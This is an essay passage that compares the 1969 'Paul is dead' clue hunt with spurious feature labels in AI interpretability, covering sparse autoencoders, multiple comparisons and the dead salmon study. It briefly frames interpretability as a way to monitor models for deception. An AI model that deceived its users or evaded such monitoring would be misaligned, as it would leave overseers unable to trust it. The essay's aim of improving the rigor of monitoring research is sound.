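# The "Paul is dead" clue hunt and false findings in AI interpretability: how to tell a real feature from an imagined one

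## What a feature is, and three things a claim about one can mean

A listener who plays the Beatles' "Revolution 9" backwards hears a voice repeat "turn me on, dead man". In the autumn of 1969, many people took the phrase as a sign that Paul McCartney, who was alive, had died. A researcher finds a set of numbers inside a language model that rises on passages about lying, and labels it "deception". Both have matched a pattern to a meaning and still have to ask what the match shows.

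Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, describes one of the field's hopes as monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour before that behaviour appears. A "deception" label based on a chance resemblance would be unreliable for this purpose.

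### Pareidolia and apophenia

Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful pattern, such as a face or a phrase, in an ambiguous or random stimulus. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026), in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, gave 81 healthy adults a tablet and a pen and asked them to draw whatever they could see in three photographs, apart from the objects actually there, and in one image of white noise. Participants saw each image for five minutes and found a median of nine things per image. The researchers detected no significant difference in this number between noise and photographs, though human-made things such as tools and vehicles made up about 28% of what participants found in noise and 15% in photographs. Counting what people find in a picture therefore reveals little about how much structure it has. The researchers told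 participants to let their imagination run free, so presumably nobody thought the patterns were real, and the experiment measures how easily people find patterns rather than how often they believe in them.

Apophenia is the wider term. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined it in 1958, in a study of how schizophrenia begins. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarises his account, in which the patient first goes through a phase of tension, like an actor waiting to go on stage, and then feels relief when the delusional meaning arrives as a revelation. Psychologists now use the word for something milder and far more common, which *The neuromodulator of exploration* defines as the tendency to perceive meaningful patterns and causal connections where none exist.

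Pareidolia is apophenia involving a single stimulus, such as hearing words in a reversed tape. Apophenia in the wider sense includes connecting those words with a photograph on an album sleeve, and both with a secret death. Interpretability researchers can make either mistake. They can read "deception" into one set of numbers, or combine a dozen such readings into a story about how a model plans to mislead its user.

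### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long. Any of these numbers, or a list of them, is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" only for units in the middle of a layer's multilayer perceptron, the block that processes each token on its own.

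Early researchers took the obvious approach of interpreting a network one neuron at a time. They found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so no short label could describe it.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (roughly, neurons in the layer). Suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that the network adds up the directions of the features present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than *n* features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting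 interference, in which a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up any active features that overlap with it.

The smallest case stores two features in one number. Let f₁ and f₂ be their strengths, which are never negative and usually zero, and let h = f₁ − f₂ be the stored number. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ is correct whenever at most one feature is active. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 2, then h = 1, and the decoder wrongly returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The scheme suits rare features because they are seldom active together. Shi and colleagues report that for two features in one dimension, a decoder of this type recovers almost all of the variance as the features become rarer, while every linear decoder loses at least half.

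Superposition remains a hypothesis, and the argument over it reopened in the autumn of 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its canonical examples. It estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata concedes that this figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, though the same neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs. A reply covering 23 open models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found that larger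 models need a smaller share of their neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. The number of neurons they need still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. This result doesn't settle what those neurons mean.

The outcome will affect which units researchers choose to label. They will still have to check the labels, because whether a unit has "one main job" is a judgement that a person or model makes by inspecting examples.

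*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a neuron, a direction in activation space, an item in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter working definition, which requires a structure to both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. That is a sensible standard for a finished finding, but in practice researchers call something a feature well before they test it causally, so "candidate feature" is often the more accurate term.

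### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidates

If a network does mix many features into few numbers, someone who wants to read them has to unmix them first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active items from a large dictionary. For an activation x, which is a list of *n* numbers, the SAE produces an approximation x̂:

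x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction in activation space, and each zⱼ is the strength with which that direction is present. Most of the z's are zero for any given token. Item *j* of the dictionary is a latent, and zⱼ is its activation. (Most versions also add a constant offset, which changes nothing here.) Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the z's from x, so as to make the following quantity small on average:

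‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from the model Gemma-2-2B, each made up of 2,304 numbers. Their dictionaries held 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active on a typical token, depending on the setting.

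The formula rewards a compact copy and has no term for meaning or for what the model goes on to output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the right underlying structure as a separate matter that needs its own evidence. The researcher also fixes the size of the dictionary in advance, so it has 73,728 places for candidates whether the network has seven thousand features or seven million. This is a good reason to call an item in the dictionary a "latent", a word that leaves open whether the item corresponds to anything the network represents.

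To label a latent, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records how active the latent is at each token, and picks out the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then reads those passages and writes the label, a short description of what they have in common.

The procedure is quick but could mislead. Sharkey and colleagues point out that interpreters may project their own concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones, and that the method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. The person writing the label also sees only the passages where the latent is most active. They don't see passages where it is weakly active, or where it is inactive but should be active if the label were right.

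Top passages also show only what activates a unit, and its effect may be different. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates that neuron does not mention John.

### Fit, origin and use

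"This latent represents deception" can therefore mean several things, and three of them need separating because the evidence for each is different.

Fit is the claim that the label predicts when the latent is active on text that wasn't used to write the label. A test of fit can be easy or hard, depending on which passages are used for contrast. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and as better supported if it predicts which unseen passages will activate the latent and which won't. Their strongest grade requires near misses and evidence that the label distinguishes this latent from similar ones. Tigges and colleagues, working with neurons, report that a judge model given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, when the contrast was random text. That is a real success, but random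 text makes the test easy. The label "crime" might separate passages about fraud from random text nearly as well as "deception" would. A passage about an undisguised robbery would distinguish the two labels, because it involves crime but not deception.

Origin is the claim that training produced the pattern, rather than the statistics of the input or the method of analysis. Similar passages, such as two recipes, share words, so even a network with random weights will tend to give them similar activations. An SAE could therefore find a "recipe" latent in a network that has learned nothing about food. The method can contribute too. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent that fails on origin may still track something true about the text, but it isn't evidence about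 what the model learned.

Use is the claim that the model's output depends on the feature in the way its label implies. Information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences talk about representation, argues that information which never becomes available to the rest of a system does not help produce its behaviour. Göbel and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which the human brain's response to face-like objects resembled its response to real faces at about 100 milliseconds, but matched its response to ordinary objects by about 250 milliseconds. An experimenter with only the early signal could decode "face" from the brain of someone who was about to treat the object as an ordinary one.

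A prominent example in interpretability comes from 2019, when Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons and that later neurons would read it back out. The finding became the original illustration of superposition. Cammarata has now withdrawn that interpretation because "nothing reads that combination". The activity was in the network all along, but two experienced researchers had misinterpreted its role.

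Changing a model's output by manipulating a feature does not necessarily show that the model normally uses that feature, because pushing hard on a direction may alter the output by a route the model does not normally take. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between a feature that predicts sentiment, one that a researcher can push to change the sentiment of the output, and one through which the model itself determines sentiment.

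Philosophers have made similar distinctions. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) works with the same criteria. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying the criteria to a task makes them less general, and that misrepresentation should not be one of them. Harding's information criterion corresponds roughly to what this report calls fit, and the second criterion to use. None corresponds to origin. Harding's criteria define when a system represents something, whereas checking origin guards against crediting training with what the text or the method supplied.

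### The same claims about a reversed record

For a record, the claim of fit is that the reversed sound resembles the phrase, ideally so closely that a listener who hadn't been told what to expect would report those words. The claim of origin is that someone put the phrase there. The claim of use is that the phrase affects people who hear the record.

With reversed messages in songs, as with features in a network, one of these claims can be true while another is false. "Rain", released by the Beatles in 1966, ends with a reversed vocal, and anyone who plays the passage backwards hears lyrics from the song, so the claims about fit and origin are both true. On "Revolution 9" a voice repeats the words "number nine", which sound something like "turn me on, dead man" in reverse. There is some fit, but no good reason to think that anyone planned it. Listening more closely can't show whether a message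 was planned, which takes other evidence, such as knowledge of how the band made the tape. Christian campaigners in the United States made a claim about use around 1980, when they said that reversed messages could slip past the conscious mind, and a California bill of 1983 treated such messages as a way of manipulating behaviour. Even a message that a band recorded on purpose might not have that effect.

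The parallel is loose in two places. Training has no intentions, so a pattern it produces is not a message. And a record affects its listeners, who are hard to experiment on, whereas a researcher can change an activation inside a model and measure how the output changes.

A pareidolic feature is a candidate feature whose label seems to fit but which fails on new data, on origin or on use. Calling a feature pareidolic does not imply that the person who found it was careless. What one can salvage depends on the kind of failure. A label that fails on new text needs to be rewritten or dropped. A latent that fails only on use might still help to sort documents, but it would be a bad place to look for the cause of the model's behaviour. A failed candidate also does not show that the network lacks the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an SAE can split one concept across several latents,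 or let a specialised latent carry part of a broader concept. A model whose "deception" latent is pareidolic may therefore still represent deception somewhere else.

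## The clue hunt of autumn 1969

The rumour of McCartney's death is more than two years older than the clues. On 7 January 1967 the roads around London were icy, and by evening a story had spread through the city that he had died in a crash on the M1 motorway. The February issue of *Beatles Book Monthly*, the fan club's magazine, carried a paragraph headed "False Rumour", which reported that the band's press officer had telephoned McCartney's house and McCartney had answered. Moriarty (1999), in *Who Buried Paul?*, calls this paragraph the earliest printed record of the story. Moriarty, a game designer, was twelve in the autumn of 1969 and spent nearly six weeks that season hunting for clues with friends.

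The rumour was easy to test in its first form, because Paul McCartney could disprove it by answering the telephone. The version that spread across American campuses in 1969 claimed that a double had replaced him, so an answered call no longer disproved it.

### From a student newspaper to a television courtroom

On 17 September 1969 the *Times-Delphic*, the student newspaper of Drake University in Des Moines, Iowa, printed an article by a sophomore named Tim Harper under the headline "Is Beatle Paul McCartney Dead?" Harper didn't own a Beatles record. He had heard the rumour from a fellow editor, as Gregurich later reported in the same newspaper.

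The Paul McCartney Project's *The “Paul Is Dead” conspiracy theory is growing* (1969), a collection of press reports from that autumn, reprints Harper's article. Harper found four clues on the sleeve of *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band*: a hand raised over McCartney's head, a left-handed guitar lying on a grave, a black armband, and a back-cover photograph in which only McCartney faces away. One of the four animal costumes on *Magical Mystery Tour* was black. "Revolution 9" played in reverse produced "Turn me on, dead man". Harper was more tentative than most who followed him. He thought McCartney might be "insane, freaked out, even dead", and asked why the band would drop clues at all if something was wrong.

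Within a week the student newspaper at Northern Illinois University had plagiarised the piece. The rumour spread from campus to campus, and on 12 October a listener rang Russ Gibb, a disc jockey at WKNR-FM in Detroit. Museum of Hoaxes' *Paul is Dead* names the caller as Tom Zarski, a student at Eastern Michigan University. He told Gibb to play "Revolution 9" backwards on the air. Gibb did, heard the phrase and, he later said, "freaked". Callers also pointed him to the end of "Strawberry Fields Forever", where a slurred voice seemed to say "I buried Paul". Most people who heard these passages afterwards presumably already knew what to listen for, which makes a phrase much easier to hear.

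One of Gibb's listeners was Fred LaBour, a University of Michigan student who was due to review the Beatles' new album, *Abbey Road*, for his college newspaper. The next morning he lined up his Beatles records on his desk and wrote a story about McCartney's death instead. *McCartney dead; new evidence brought to light* (1969) appeared in the Michigan Daily on 14 October. In LaBour's story, McCartney drove away from the recording studio in November 1966, crashed his Aston Martin and lost the top of his head. The other Beatles held a look-alike contest, hired an orphan from Edinburgh called William Campbell, and began to release the truth slowly through clues on their records. LaBour went through the albums one by one, ending with a resurrected McCartney walking out of a cemetery on the cover of *Abbey Road*.

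Every copy was gone by noon, and the newspaper printed two more runs. On 19 October WKNR broadcast a two-hour programme, "The Beatle Plot", with two professors, two record-industry executives and an astrologer. In the early hours of 21 October the New York station WABC took a disc jockey off the air for discussing the rumour. The next day more than a hundred newspaper stories covered it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Misinformation and the saga of ‘Paul is Dead’* (2021). McCartney, who had a baby daughter and didn't much want to see anyone, left that day for his farm in Scotland.

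A team from *Life* magazine walked several miles over moor and mud to the farm, where McCartney shouted at them and soaked the photographer with a bucket of water. He then changed his mind, drove after them, and offered an interview and a family picture in exchange for the film. He appeared on the cover of the issue dated 7 November. The Paul McCartney Project's *Interview for Life Magazine* reproduces his answers to the main clues, which begin with "It is all bloody stupid." In the same interview he said that "the Beatle thing is over". The band had in fact broken up in private, but the people playing its records backwards for secrets paid almost no attention to his statement.

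The last large event was a television programme for which the production company RKO brought LaBour, Gibb and several others to Los Angeles to testify in a studio courtroom. The celebrity lawyer F. Lee Bailey asked the questions. LaBour confessed to Bailey beforehand that he had made the story up. According to LaBour's account in *Riders' Too Slim made music history with Beatles 'clues'* (DeYoung, 2004), Bailey paused for a long time, answered, "We have an hour of television to do", and told him to play along. The New Republic's *Rumors Before The Internet* quotes nearly the same exchange from another interview, but both versions depend on LaBour's memory.

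WOR, a New York station, broadcast the programme on 30 November. McCartney's brother, the Beatles' manager Allen Klein and a family friend spoke against the rumour, and Bailey left the verdict to the viewers. When Bailey asked LaBour whether he knew for a fact that his article was true, LaBour said, "No, I don't."

### How much LaBour invented

Later accounts disagree about how many of his clues LaBour invented. Today I Found Out's *How the Rumor That Paul McCartney Died in 1966* (2015) says he made up all of them, while About the Beatles' *I Read the News Today* says he made up most. Columbia Journalism Review also attributes to him the clue about the number plate of a Volkswagen on the *Abbey Road* cover.

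"All" can't be right, because Harper had published several of the same clues four weeks earlier, including the raised hand, the flower guitar, the turned back and the reversed "Revolution 9". LaBour also got some clues from the radio, though his accounts of how many have varied. He told Petrusso (1990), in *Daily reviewer caused panic*, that the caller had "like two clues". In 2004 he told DeYoung it was three or four. In a 2015 interview, excerpted in The Glass Onion Beatles Journal's *Promotor of Paul is dead myth plays* (2015), he called them "numerous".

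LaBour mostly added meaning to details that already existed. The badge on McCartney's sleeve, the black flower in his lapel, the bare feet and the empty shoes were all real, and LaBour interpreted them as signs of death. "I didn't research that, but it sounded good," he told DeYoung of the idea that dead men go without shoes. He invented other details entirely. These included William Campbell, whom he first called Glenn Campbell but renamed because that seemed too close to a real singer's name, and "voice print studies" that had detected a slight difference between the two McCartneys. He also wrote that "Octopus's Garden", a song title on *Abbey Road*, was British naval slang for a cemetery.

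The number plate clue probably isn't LaBour's, since his passage on the *Abbey Road* cover describes the four men, their clothes, the cigarette in McCartney's hand and the supposed cemetery, but no car. Other people have misremembered the article too. DeYoung says LaBour called the raised hand a Mafia sign, but the 1969 article calls it a symbol "to mystics". LaBour's own newspaper, The Michigan Daily, introduced an extract in *Celebrating more than a century of news* (2005) by suggesting that the article prompted Gibb to look for hidden messages, when Gibb's programme had prompted the article.

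LaBour meant the piece as a satire of reviewers who find hidden messages in records. He and his editors made it look official with a copyright notice and an assurance that "Mr. LaBour says it's all true." Some readers took it seriously. On 4 November *The Decree*, a North Carolina student newspaper, reprinted the article as *McCartney; OPD?* (1969) and got LaBour's first name wrong. An editor's note referred readers who wanted to know more about the voice studies to a news agency's release.

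By then LaBour had already admitted that he had imagined the whole story, with only the clues to go on, and he was calling it "a working hypothesis". *Clues Do Not a Dead Man Make*, Magalif's long survey of the craze, reported this in the Harvard Crimson, another student newspaper, on 23 October, nine days after the story began circulating.

### What the clues turned out to be

| Clue | What clue hunters made of it | What it turned out to be | Type |
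|---|---|---|---|
| Voice at the end of "Strawberry Fields Forever" | "I buried Paul" | John Lennon saying "cranberry sauce" | Misheard |
| "Revolution 9" in reverse | "Turn me on, dead man" | A tape loop of a voice repeating "number nine" | Misheard |
| Badge on McCartney's sleeve, *Sgt. Pepper* | "O.P.D.", for "Officially Pronounced Dead" | "O.P.P.", for Ontario Provincial Police | Misread, with an invented meaning |
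| Volkswagen's number plate, *Abbey Road* | "28IF", McCartney's age if he had lived | LMW 281F; McCartney was 27 | Misread |
| Figure in black, *Magical Mystery Tour* | McCartney dressed as a walrus | Lennon | Misread |
| William Campbell | The double who replaced McCartney | A character in LaBour's article | Invented |
| The word "walrus" | Greek for "corpse" | Not a Greek word | Invented |
| "The walrus was Paul", in "Glass Onion" | A confession by the band | Lennon's joke on people who over-read his lyrics | Teasing |
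| Hyacinths on the *Sgt. Pepper* cover | McCartney's guitar, or the letters "PAUL?" | A guitar that a young assistant had asked to make | Deliberate, but with no message |
| Hands above McCartney's head in several pictures | A sign of death | An accident, a running joke, or some of each | Unsettled |

Within days, listeners had two competing readings of the slurred voice on "Strawberry Fields Forever". LaBour told his readers to play the record at 45 revolutions per minute and hear "I buried Paul". Two of them, Donald Moylan and David Thompson, replied in The Michigan Daily's *News startles McCartney fans* (1969) that at normal speed it sounded like "I'm very bored". They added that the second word ended in a "y" sound at every speed, which "buried" does not. Lennon always maintained that he was saying "cranberry sauce", and Moriarty thinks a different mix, released by the band decades later,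 settles the matter because the words are clear in it. Moylan and Thompson had the wrong phrase, but they were right about the "y" sound, which ends "cranberry". In 2021, Columbia Journalism Review still gave the words as "I buried Paul" and suggested that Lennon was worried about having drowned out McCartney's playing.

McCartney misread the badge too, although he had worn it. He told *Life* that he had picked up "that OPD badge" in Canada and that it perhaps stood for Ontario Police Department. The badge did come from Canada, but it reads "O.P.P." in other photographs from the same session, which the public hadn't seen in 1969. Moriarty explains that a fold in the sleeve distorts the last letter in the published picture. The clue began with an honest misreading that anyone could have made, and LaBour added the claim that the letters were a standard British abbreviation.

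The Beatles did put obscure things on their records, so it would have been a mistake to reject every clue in advance. LaBour was right to cite the reversed vocal on "Rain" as a precedent. Clue hunters also correctly reported that the end of "I Am the Walrus" contained lines about death from *King Lear*. Behind the music, actors perform the scene in which Oswald dies and Gloucester asks, "What, is he dead?" The band had mixed these words into the song, but the clue hunters had no reason to connect them with McCartney.

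"Glass Onion" comes closer to supporting the hunters. The band released the song in November 1968, ten months before Harper's article, and in it Lennon offers "another clue for you all" before announcing that the walrus was Paul. He wrote it in response to the nonsense people had talked about *Sgt. Pepper*. In an interview shortly before his death, he called the line a joke and said he had included it partly out of guilt about leaving McCartney. In the terms set out earlier, the claim about origin holds here, since Lennon did plant a mock clue about McCartney for people who collected clues, although the song doesn't mention McCartney's death. The joke gave a sensible listener some reason to suspect that other clues were deliberate, and Magalif took it as proof that the Beatles were "obviously trying to say something about Paul".

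Two visual clues remain unresolved. Moriarty counts seven hands above McCartney's head over about a year and a half, says that no other Beatle ever has one, and suspects that somebody noticed the first hand and turned it into a running gag. Derek Taylor, the band's press officer, called the hand on *Sgt. Pepper* an accident. How surprising seven hands are depends on how many other coincidences people would have accepted as clues. The second clue is the black flower that McCartney wears in a *Magical Mystery Tour* photograph while the other three wear red. He told *Life* that they had run out of red ones, but Moriarty points out that in the film of the same scene McCartney receives a bouquet of red flowers and dances around with it. This casts doubt on McCartney's explanation, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan, since people often give careless answers to questions they find silly.

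### How clues survived correction

The Volkswagen's plate reads LMW 281F. To get "28IF", a clue hunter had to drop the first three letters and read the numeral 1 as a capital I. The age was still wrong, because McCartney had turned 27 in June. In the mock trial a witness, apparently LaBour, testified that McCartney would be "in his 28th year of existence". Bailey restated this as being 27 and approaching his 28th birthday, and the witness agreed. Other believers cited a supposed Hindu custom under which a baby is one year old at birth, or age is counted from conception.

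The phrase "in his 28th year" is accurate for a man of 27, so it rescues the clue well, but the clue no longer excludes much. A plate with "27IF" on it would have matched his age directly, so the hunters could now accept either number. They also found a use for the letters they had dropped, reading "LMW" as "Linda McCartney weeps" or "Linda McCartney, widow". McCartney hadn't yet met Linda Eastman in November 1966, so by the believers' own account she had married the double.

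Explanations of the walrus changed in a similar way. In September Harper described it as "supposedly the Viking symbol of death". In October LaBour said the word was Greek for "corpse". Magalif had heard that the walrus was an Eskimo symbol and asked LaBour, who replied that he had studied the Eskimos and knew of no such thing. At the mock trial, a witness mentioned speculation about Roman, Dutch and "Eskimoan" mythology. People variously called the raised hand a Greek, American Indian or mystical symbol, and a New York disc jockey explained McCartney's bare feet as the way Italians bury their dead. They settled on the meaning first and found sources for it afterward. When several people agree that something is a symbol of death but each assigns it to a different culture, probably none of them has looked it up.

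Denials were even easier to explain away, since people involved in a cover-up would be expected to deny it. John Small of WKNR, whom Magalif quotes, went further, saying that "whether Paul is dead or alive, there is a hoax here somewhere". On this view, the Beatles had planted the clues for fun or for some religious purpose of Lennon's, which could be true even if McCartney was alive and well. Magalif, who was sceptical of LaBour and joked about the plate, ended up favouring a version of this view. But he noted that a band that wanted people to find its clues would hardly have denied the rumour.

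After McCartney appeared in *Life*, hunters searched the magazine for clues. Moriarty recalls that the last photograph in the article showed a hand over McCartney's head. The back of the cover carried a Ford advertisement, and anyone who held the page up to a light could see the car run through McCartney's body and cut off the top of his head. Meanwhile an underground newspaper, *RAT Subterranean News*, had printed an interview with Philip Shears of Chelsea, supposedly the father of the double. In this version the double was Billy Shears, the singer the Beatles introduce in the first song on *Sgt. Pepper*, rather than William Campbell. The two stories couldn't both be true, but the contradiction doesn't seem to have hurt the hunt.

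### Why people kept looking

Social scientists studied the rumour in the 1970s. Suczek (1972), in *The curious case of the "death" of Paul McCartney*, sorted participants into believers, sceptics who suspected a publicity stunt to sell records, and "unbelievers" who regarded the episode as a sign of social or mental illness. Age was the most obvious difference between the believers and everyone else. Suczek found the preoccupation with hidden meaning most striking, and tentatively connected it with a search for meaning at a time when young people were rejecting traditional authorities.

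The psychologists Ralph Rosnow and Gary Fine considered the pleasure of the search more important, which people could share and which did them no harm if they were wrong. They also thought that the official report on President Kennedy's assassination and the public's distrust of President Johnson had prepared a generation to disbelieve what it was told. Harper has said that the Vietnam War had much the same effect on his fellow students.

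These explanations don't conflict, and they are hard to test against one another. Richard Tofel's account in Columbia Journalism Review fits Rosnow and Fine's best. Tofel, who was twelve at the time, remembers furious arguments in a school corridor but no grief. Nobody held vigils or left flowers. His wife and her friends were all convinced that McCartney was dead and talked of little else for days, but they did not cry. Moriarty remembers real fright around Halloween, and also having more fun than at almost any time since.

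LPs also helped the hunt as physical objects, a role Lavoie examines in a more recent study. Their sleeves were a foot across, the *Sgt. Pepper* sleeve was crowded with detail, and *Magical Mystery Tour* included a 24-page picture booklet. A listener could turn a disc backwards with one finger to hear it in reverse. Moriarty's group also listed phrases that a guilty Beatle might hide, such as "Paul is a corpse", recorded themselves saying them, reversed the tape, and listened for the resulting noises on the albums. This produced no new clues that autumn, and they more or less forgot about it once the excitement had died down.

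### The checks people tried

Press denials did the least to settle the question. The Beatles' company, Apple, denied the story repeatedly, and McCartney supplied a line adapted from Mark Twain about exaggerated rumours of his death. It "did little to quell the intrigue", according to The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney denies reports of his death* (1969). One would expect a company to deny the story whether its star was alive or it was concealing his death, so a denial can't help anyone decide between the two.

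McCartney gave an interview to a BBC radio reporter on 24 October, and British and American stations broadcast parts of it. LaBour's article had already described a double who could imitate McCartney's speech and singing almost perfectly, so hearing his voice on the radio also failed to persuade anyone who accepted the story.

Photographs had the same weakness in principle, since the double was supposed to look like McCartney, yet the *Life* cover seems to have worked. Most people accepted after it that he was alive. The picture came with a family, a farm, an irritable interview and specific answers about the badge and the shoes, so readers had more evidence than a face that a double could share. The craze was also several weeks old and may have been fading already, so we can't credit the magazine alone. Measuring photographs has not always been more reliable than looking at them. In 2009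 the Italian edition of *Wired* reported that two forensic consultants had measured McCartney's skull in selected photographs from before and after November 1966 and concluded that they showed different men.

Some clues could be tested directly. Hunters found telephone numbers in the pattern of stars on the cover of *Magical Mystery Tour*, and the number depended on which way up they held the cover and whether they used a mirror. Thousands of people rang these numbers. One belonged to a journalist on the *Guardian* in London, who had to change it after a week of calls, most of them at his expense, from strangers asking for Billy Shears. Each call tested the clue and failed to confirm it, but the next caller didn't know that. Someone also telephoned a professor of Greek at Columbia University to ask about "walrus". By LaBour's account, the professor had never heard of the word, which refuted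 that clue.

Inspecting the objects was the most reliable way to check any single clue, and starting required no special access. Three days after LaBour's article, Moylan and Thompson had listened to the record at its proper speed and pointed out that the "cemetery" wall on *Abbey Road* looked like many ordinary English walls, with cars parked behind it. They also listed the people who would have had to keep quiet, from the police and hospital staff to the sound engineers. Magalif noted that the badge could just as easily be read as "O.P.P." and that George Harrison wore the same medal that LaBour had interpreted as honoring McCartney's heroic death. Later evidence, such as the alternative photographs and mixes, resolved several of these doubts.

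But there were dozens of clues, and each inspection ruled out only one. Magalif dismissed the badge, the medal, the plate and the Greek walrus, but still wrote that "the clues are real". The belief that survived, which Tofel calls "Paul is Dead 2.0", was that McCartney was alive and the band had been playing a game with its fans. In a 2013 poll of Americans, 5% of respondents believed that McCartney was dead. Among those old enough to have been adults in 1969, only 1% did, but one in four were "not sure". Tofel guesses that many of those who were unsure believe the band was playing a game, though the poll didn't include a question about this.

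A joke letter on the same page as Moylan and Thompson's served as another check. Two readers, signing as Fargo Berman and T. Falconridge Blake, told the newspaper that LaBour had missed the real story. They claimed that Bob Dylan had died on his motorcycle three years earlier and that surgeons had altered McCartney's face so he could take Dylan's place. As proof, they cited the strange face on the cover of *Nashville Skyline*, the changed singing voice, and a duet with Johnny Cash, supposedly included to ease listeners into the new sound. They offered to supply similar information about Joan Baez and Richard Nixon.

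## Searching a large record until something matches

The joke letter about Bob Dylan's death applied LaBour's method to a different singer. Its writers had plenty of details to search and loose rules about which ones counted. With enough details and loose enough rules, a search will turn up clues to almost any story, and simple arithmetic shows how many to expect.

### How many matches chance supplies

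Suppose a search covers *N* items, and each has a probability *p* of matching the searcher's theme by accident. The expected number of accidental matches is

Np

If the items are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

because (1 − p)ᴺ is the probability that every item fails to match.

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents each. If one latent in 10,000 had top passages that suggested deception by accident (a rate invented for illustration), a researcher searching one of these dictionaries for deception should expect about seven accidental matches, and the probability of at least one would be above 99.9%. Finding a "deception" latent would therefore be almost no evidence that the model represents deception, however convincing its passages look.

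Only the second formula assumes that latents match independently of one another. Latents are often similar, so accidental matches tend to come in clumps. The average number of matches is still seven, but one dictionary might have none and another thirty.

Loose rules for what counts as a match raise *p*. A researcher who would also have accepted "manipulation", "secrecy", "betrayal" or "pretending" is searching for five themes, and if each is as common as the first, the expected number of accidental matches rises to 37. Searching dictionaries of the same size for three layers of the model triples *N* and raises the expected number to about 110. The clue hunters raised *N* by playing records backwards and at the wrong speed, and *p* by accepting a flower, a raised hand or a bare foot as a sign of death. If the records and sleeves offered 2,000 details, and one in fifty could pass as a sign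 of death, they would have found forty clues even though McCartney was alive.

Nobody can look up the true value of *p* for a theme like deception, but a searcher can estimate it by running the whole search on something that can't contain what they are looking for.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A functional MRI scanner divides the head into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers test every voxel for a change in signal while the subject does a task. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if the task had no effect.

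Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels registered as responding to the photographs, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The formula Np gives about eight expected false positives. Signals in neighbouring voxels are correlated, partly because the researchers smoothed the data, so false positives clump together. That may account for the excess over eight, and it probably made the false positives look more like an active brain region. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much more lenient thresholds.

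The mistake was common at the time. In the paper that followed the original poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 studies in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* corrected for multiple comparisons, as did 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Many of the other researchers relied on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size, but Bennett's team cites simulations in which a threshold of 0.005 and a ten-voxel minimum produced significant clusters in nearly every set of pure noise.

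*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers randomized BERT's weights, so the network had learned nothing, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted each layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Then they tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several components correlated significantly at p < 0.05.

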